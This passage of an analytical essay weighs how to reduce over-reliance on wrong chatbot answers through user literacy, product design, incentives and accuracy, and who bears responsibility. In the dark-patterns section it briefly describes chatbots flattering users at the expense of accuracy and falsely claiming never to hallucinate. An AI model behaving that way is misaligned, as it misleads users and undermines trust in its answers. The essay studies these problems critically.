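This memorable lesson may teach the wrong thing. In the experiment by Landes and colleagues, people who had seen an assistant give ridiculous answers trusted it less but were just as likely to follow its later advice when it sounded sensible. Pupils who laugh at "Mail" will know that AI makes absurd mistakes, but they need to catch the mistakes that look like correct answers.

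Information Matters' *Confidence without comprehension* (2025), an article for librarians, makes a better case for literacy. It concedes that polished answers discourage people from checking sources, and concludes that lessons should focus on uncertainty and interpretation instead of how to operate the tool. Rebecca Winthrop of the Brookings Institution told Gecker and Bynum that good AI literacy "includes knowing when not to use it". OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer schools training in how to use their products, but a company's own course may not emphasise when not to use them.

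Governments have mixed motives too. China's framework is partly meant to produce innovative talent and make the country a leader in technology, and a course can do that without making pupils better at rejecting wrong answers. But Chinese officials also want schools to judge AI literacy by pupils' practical work, so a school could easily test whether pupils catch mistakes by planting a few in an AI answer and seeing who finds them.

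### Is literacy a deflection?

Jutla, a doctor at Columbia University and the New York State Psychiatric Institute, makes the sharpest attack on teaching users in *AI literacy is a deflection of responsibility* (2026). This letter to a neuroscience journal responds to a published case of psychosis associated with chatbot use. The doctors who described the case had suggested that better AI literacy might help prevent others.

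In the letter, Jutla points out that the patient already had extensive experience with language models and understood well how they work. Jutla argues that the conversational format persuades people even when they know better, and that companies chose it knowing this. They also advertise their products as near-superhuman, because someone who treats a chatbot as an oracle will keep using it and pay for a subscription. Jutla compares this with commercial gambling, where the industry steered research and policy towards problem gamblers and away from its own practices.

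In the article that carried Pichai's warning, the BBC described Google's AI Mode as aimed at giving people the experience of talking to an expert. A company that markets AI this way asks a lot of people when it tells them not to trust it blindly. Pichai also recommended using AI alongside other tools, such as Google Search, but Google had been building its chatbot into Search since that May.

But the letter is weaker evidence about wrong answers than its title suggests. It concerns delusions, which most people who get a wrong answer don't have, and one patient can't show whether education helps people on average. The gambling analogy is also imperfect, because a casino makes money directly when its customers lose. An AI company gains from being trusted, usually gains nothing from being wrong, and may lose customers who discover the errors.

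People can also support literacy without excusing the companies. Jutla acknowledges that the doctors who reported the case had called for regulation and safer products. The charge of deflection is most justified when a company recommends literacy instead of fixing something it could fix. According to BOOM's *Sundar Pichai Warns*, Gina Neff, a professor of responsible AI at Queen Mary University of London, made a similar complaint about Pichai's remarks, urging Google to take more responsibility for accuracy rather than shift the problem to its users.

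### Changing products

Microsoft's guide for product teams says over-reliance occurs "typically because AI system design makes it difficult to spot errors". Yet Microsoft's own consumer terms told people not to rely on Copilot for important advice. The guide recommends that designers make errors easier to spot and answers easier to check, and give users a realistic picture of what the system can do. It also suggests that teams imagine the headline if their users over-relied on the product, and warns that the risk is higher when an AI system can act before anyone has reviewed the action.

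Microsoft's guide gives no figure for how often design is to blame, and "typically" is a natural word to use in advice for designers. The same page lists low AI literacy, lack of expertise, unfamiliarity with the task and high trust in AI as risk factors. The guide therefore supports changing products, but it doesn't show that products matter more than users.

A more critical account comes from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a non-profit organisation in Washington. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, list 37 design patterns that may deceive or manipulate chatbot users. They argue that many chatbots feel seamless and authoritative, which makes people less likely to question what they read. Several of the patterns bear on wrong answers:

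- Hallucination, when a chatbot presents false information with confidence.
- Selective framing, when it leaves out other views or implies that a question has one simple answer.
- Sycophancy, when it agrees with the user at the expense of accuracy.
- Misrepresentation, as when a chatbot says that it never hallucinates.

Calling hallucination a dark pattern stretches the term, which originally described websites built to trick people. Joshi and colleagues accept that hallucination may be a technical fault, and define dark patterns by their effect on users, whatever the designer intended. That definition is reasonable for a list of risks, but the difference between a deliberate design and a technical fault matters more in a law, because a regulator can order a company to redesign a misleading button but can't order it to stop its model from making mistakes.

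The list is also a review of earlier research on dark patterns, applied to chatbots with examples. It doesn't measure how common the patterns are or how much they change what people believe, and it describes many of the effects as hypothetical. Its recommendations concern privacy, autonomy, emotional manipulation and money, and barely cover checking answers. The most relevant one is independent testing for sycophancy, with published scores. This would help buyers compare products and give companies a reason to compete on making them less sycophantic.

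Other critics want to replace the chat window. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, argue that a chatbot usually gives one complete-looking response, whereas a search engine shows several sources that people have to compare. The chatbot then often offers a choice of next steps, which moves the conversation along and hides the option of disputing its answer. They want more tools with sliders, simulations and structured queries, so that people can see how changing the input changes the output. They point to Google's NotebookLM, an existing product that answers from documents the user has uploaded and cites them line by line.

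The experiment on choosing cars partly supports this, but people liked the AI tool more than an ordinary search engine, even though the tool misled them. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues did not test any of their alternatives, and they accept that conversation benefits language learners and people with certain disabilities.

For chatbots that remain, they suggest offering several answers to questions that have more than one good answer. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda, similarly proposes including several voices in one conversation. Disagreement between the voices would be a useful sign that an answer needs checking. However, Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues also cite research in which models of different sizes from different companies, asked for a metaphor for time, all gave one of two answers. If models also share mistakes, several voices could agree on a wrong answer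 and make it more convincing than one voice would.

The main difficulty with changing products by law is that recommendations conflict. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues recommend explanations, while Microsoft warns that explanations can increase trust even when they are wrong, and that merely displaying sources can do the same. The experiments described earlier support Microsoft's warning, so a law requiring every chatbot to explain its answers might have made over-reliance worse. Legislators could instead require companies to test how often their users accept wrong answers and reject right ones, and to publish the results, but let the companies decide how to improve. Microsoft already tells its teams to test remedies on users.

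Ambrose opposes bans on sycophancy, partly because the term is hard to define and partly because a study in *Science* found that users prefer sycophantic models even when those models give bad advice. Definition is a real problem, since a vague ban could also cover ordinary good manners. But the study seems to count against Ambrose's conclusion. If people prefer the model that gives them worse advice, competition will tend to favor it, and a company that made its chatbot more candid could lose business. This is a fairly standard case for regulation, or at least for telling people about the effect before they choose a model.

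### Changing the setting

People who know how to check an answer and have a well-designed product may still not check it when a deadline is close. Employers and schools set the deadlines, the rewards and the time for review, so policy could also target them. This position has no obvious advocate, perhaps because no ministry or company controls everyone's working day. The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight come closest to it, because they give some duties to employers.

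Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues describe workplaces that encourage "tokenmaxxing", or using AI as much as possible whether or not it improves the work. Employees there may feel obliged to use AI for tasks they doubt it can do. The paper also cites research on "AI brain fry", the mental fatigue of continually monitoring and correcting output they don't fully trust.

Some evidence from earlier sections supports changing the setting. Knowledge workers said they lacked time to think critically or that checking wasn't their job, and participants in Shaw and Nave's third study rejected far more wrong answers when they received a bonus and feedback. But in the same research, a tight deadline barely changed how often people followed wrong answers, though it made them worse at finding the right one. Extra time may therefore help only people who can use it.

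Suppose an employee uses an AI assistant that is wrong 5% of the time, and a two-minute check finds 80% of its errors. By the rule given earlier, the check is worthwhile if an error wastes more than 50 minutes. An error that wastes a day of the company's time is well above that threshold. But if a manager notices only one error in ten, the employee has a reason to check only if the penalty for each noticed error is as bad for them as losing more than 500 minutes. A manager could impose penalties that harsh, but people might respond by hiding their mistakes. It would be simpler to count the two minutes as part of the job, which removes most of the burden on the employee.

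Schools have a similar problem. If an essay's grade depends only on the finished text, a pupil who spends an hour tracing claims to their sources gets the same mark as one who doesn't, unless the teacher spots a mistake. Giving marks for the tracing would change that but make more work for the teacher.

Much chatbot use happens at home, where nobody sets the deadline or pays for review, so changing workplaces wouldn't help someone asking about a rash. Employers may also resist, because they bought AI to save the hours that checking would take. But an employer doesn't need everyone to check everything. It can decide which outputs could do serious damage and have someone who knows the subject review those. Subject knowledge matters because, as Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues note, people who reliably catch a chatbot's errors in their own field often go on trusting it in others. A tax accountant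 can review AI advice on tax well but may be overconfident when reviewing its advice on employment law.

### Making answers more accurate

If the AI is right, it doesn't matter much that nobody checked. Pichai and Neff both value accuracy, though they disagree about who is responsible for the remaining errors. Pichai told the BBC that Google takes pride in its work to give people information that is as accurate as possible. Making answers more accurate also requires the least from users, who need no lessons, extra clicks or time for review.

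The usual objection is that people miss a larger share of errors as errors become rare, as discussed in the first section. Microsoft also cautions in its guide that rare mistakes might be harder to detect, but it presents this as a consideration for designers and gives no figures.

How much this matters depends on how careful people were to begin with. Let *e* be the share of answers that are wrong and *m* the share of wrong answers that people accept, so that accepted errors are *e* × *m* of all answers. The worst that can happen after an improvement is that people stop catching errors altogether and *m* rises to 1. Even then, accepted errors fall as long as:

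- new error rate < old error rate × old *m*

In Shaw and Nave's first study, people who consulted the chatbot followed about 80% of its wrong answers. If ordinary users are that trusting, cutting the error rate by more than a fifth would leave them accepting fewer wrong answers even if they stopped checking entirely. For a careful professional who misses only 5% of errors, the error rate would have to fall to less than a twentieth of its old level to guarantee an improvement. The objection about complacency is therefore weak for casual users and much stronger for pharmacists, pilots and anyone else whose checking already works.

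The formula counts errors per answer, but people may ask a better assistant more questions. Someone who gets 20 answers a week from an assistant that is wrong 5% of the time receives one wrong answer a week. If the error rate falls to 1% and the same person starts asking 200 questions a week, they receive two. They also receive 198 right answers, so they may well be better off, but not if they have begun to trust the assistant with decisions where a single mistake does serious harm. Microsoft similarly says that the harm from over-reliance can be high even when mistakes are infrequent.

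More accurate models would also probably do little to fix poor communication between users and models, or under-reliance. In the study by Bean and colleagues, members of the public who consulted language models identified the relevant medical conditions far less often than the models did alone. Doctors have under-relied on models by rejecting correct advice.

### Why the choice is a false one

Each of the four proposals changes a different term in the earlier rule that checking is worthwhile when *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*, where *p* is the chance of an error, *d* is the chance of finding it, *L* is the loss from it, and *c* is the effort of checking.

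| Proposal | Who would have to act | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Teach users | Ministries, schools, employers | Raises *d*, and improves people's estimate of *p* |
| Change products | AI companies | Lowers *c*, raises *d*, and shows where *p* is high |
| Change the setting | Employers and schools | Lowers *c*, and makes the checker feel more of *L* |
| Make answers more accurate | AI companies | Lowers *p* |

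Training users and redesigning the product can together make checking worthwhile when neither would alone, because their effects multiply. Suppose an assistant is wrong 5% of the time, an error would waste an hour, a check takes two minutes, and an untrained user finds only one error in five. A check then saves an average of 0.6 minutes (0.05 × 0.2 × 60), less than the two it takes. Training that doubles the user's success rate raises the saving to 1.2 minutes, still less than two. A redesign that halves the time for a check cuts it to one minute, but the saving without training is only 0.6. With both changes, a check saves 1.2 minutes and takes one, so it is worthwhile, and the credit can't meaningfully be divided between them.

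Improving the product can also make training users less useful. When answers are more accurate, checking them catches fewer errors, so a workplace that has trained everyone to verify may find that fewer checks are worth the time. That is a good outcome if the answers really are more accurate, and a reason to keep the training focused on the kinds of question where errors persist.

In experiments, incentives and presentation both change what people do, but we can't tell from the results which matters more. Shaw and Nave's bonus and feedback had a larger effect than Kim and colleagues' first-person hedges. That doesn't show that motivation matters more than design, because the researchers chose the size of each change. The bonus was 20 cents, though it could have been two cents or 20 dollars, and the hedges appeared on half of the answers. A smaller bonus and a stronger hedge could reverse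 the order. The two experiments also used different tasks, and people could search the web in only one of them.

In *The Decision to Verify*, a warm tone had about the same effect as an extra standard deviation of trust in chatbots. That result depends on how much participants differed in trust and how warm the researchers made the chatbot. If everyone trusted chatbots equally, trust would explain none of the differences in their behavior, even if they all trusted chatbots far too much.

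### Cause, cheapest fix and duty

People who argue about whether users or products are "responsible" are often answering different questions. One is why the error got through. Another is who could prevent such errors at the lowest cost, whom law and economics scholars call the "cheapest cost avoider". A third is who ought to act, or pay when something goes wrong. These questions can have different answers even in a single case.

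Jake Moffatt's dispute with Air Canada arose both because the airline's chatbot gave him a wrong answer and because he didn't check it. The problem was almost certainly easier for the airline to fix, since it could correct the chatbot once, whereas every bereaved customer would otherwise have to compare two pages of its website. The tribunal also placed the duty on the airline, but its reason was that a company is answerable for what it tells its customers. That reason would have applied even if the chatbot had been hard to fix.

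When a lawyer files a court citation that a model invented, both are again causes, because the model made up the case and the lawyer didn't look it up. The cheapest fix may well be a product that automatically checks every citation against a legal database before showing it. But the duty to check still falls on the lawyer, who signed the filing and holds a licence partly in exchange for taking that kind of responsibility. A better product would make the duty easier to carry out without transferring it to the software company.

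A company makes a product change once for everybody, so it can take less time overall than teaching each user, depending on how much time the change takes from users afterwards. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users. A two-hour lesson for each of them takes 20 million hours. A redesign that occupies 100 engineers for a year takes about 200,000 hours, or 72 seconds per user. But if the redesign adds a five-second pause to every answer, someone who asks 20 questions a week loses about 87 minutes a year, and in less than a year and a half the pause has taken more time than the lesson. The lesson would also be of some use with other chatbots. Links that open at the right sentence take very little of users' time compared with compulsory delays.

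The question of who should pay remains even when the cost is clear. A government might reasonably decide that companies should bear the cost of errors because they profit from the product, know most about how it fails and can spread the expense over many customers. It might also decide that a professional who was paid to check should answer for not checking. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues use the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which blame falls on the person using an automated system. An employee who has to approve 200 AI-written letters a day and is disciplined for the one that was wrong would be an example.

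If companies have to compensate people for wrong answers, they have a reason to look for the cheapest fix, which is useful because regulators seldom know what it is. But that fix may not help users. A company will probably just add a disclaimer if that is enough to avoid liability. If it can't avoid liability any other way, it may stop its chatbot from answering medical and legal questions at all, including the many it would have answered correctly.

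### What Canadians think

Poll respondents tend to favour putting the duty on companies. *Canadians' Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, February 2026) reports a nationally representative survey of 1,454 people. Asked who is primarily responsible when chatbots harm young people, 56% chose AI companies, 12% parents, 9% the young people themselves and 8% government.

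Most respondents supported stricter rules on how chatbots interact with young people (69%), and most also supported AI literacy education (62%). If the same people answered both questions, at least 31% supported both (69 + 62 − 100).

The centre calls the 56% an "unambiguous democratic mandate" for placing obligations on companies. That is too strong for over-reliance, because the survey covered harm to young people in general, from misinformation to emotional dependence and self-harm. It didn't cover adults who copy false figures into spreadsheets, and people may well expect more of an adult at work than of a 14-year-old at home. In the survey, 81% were worried that chatbots expose young people to misinformation and 79% were worried about the effect on critical thinking, but worrying about misinformation doesn't imply a view on who should catch it.

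"Primarily responsible" could also refer to any of the three questions. Some respondents may have meant that companies cause the harm, others that companies could most easily prevent it, and others that companies should pay because they can afford to. Public opinion is relevant to the last question because how to share the cost of an accident depends partly on what a society considers fair, and voters are entitled to a say. It isn't relevant to the first, because the number of the 1,454 respondents who blamed companies doesn't change how a friendlier tone affects whether people believe a wrong answer.
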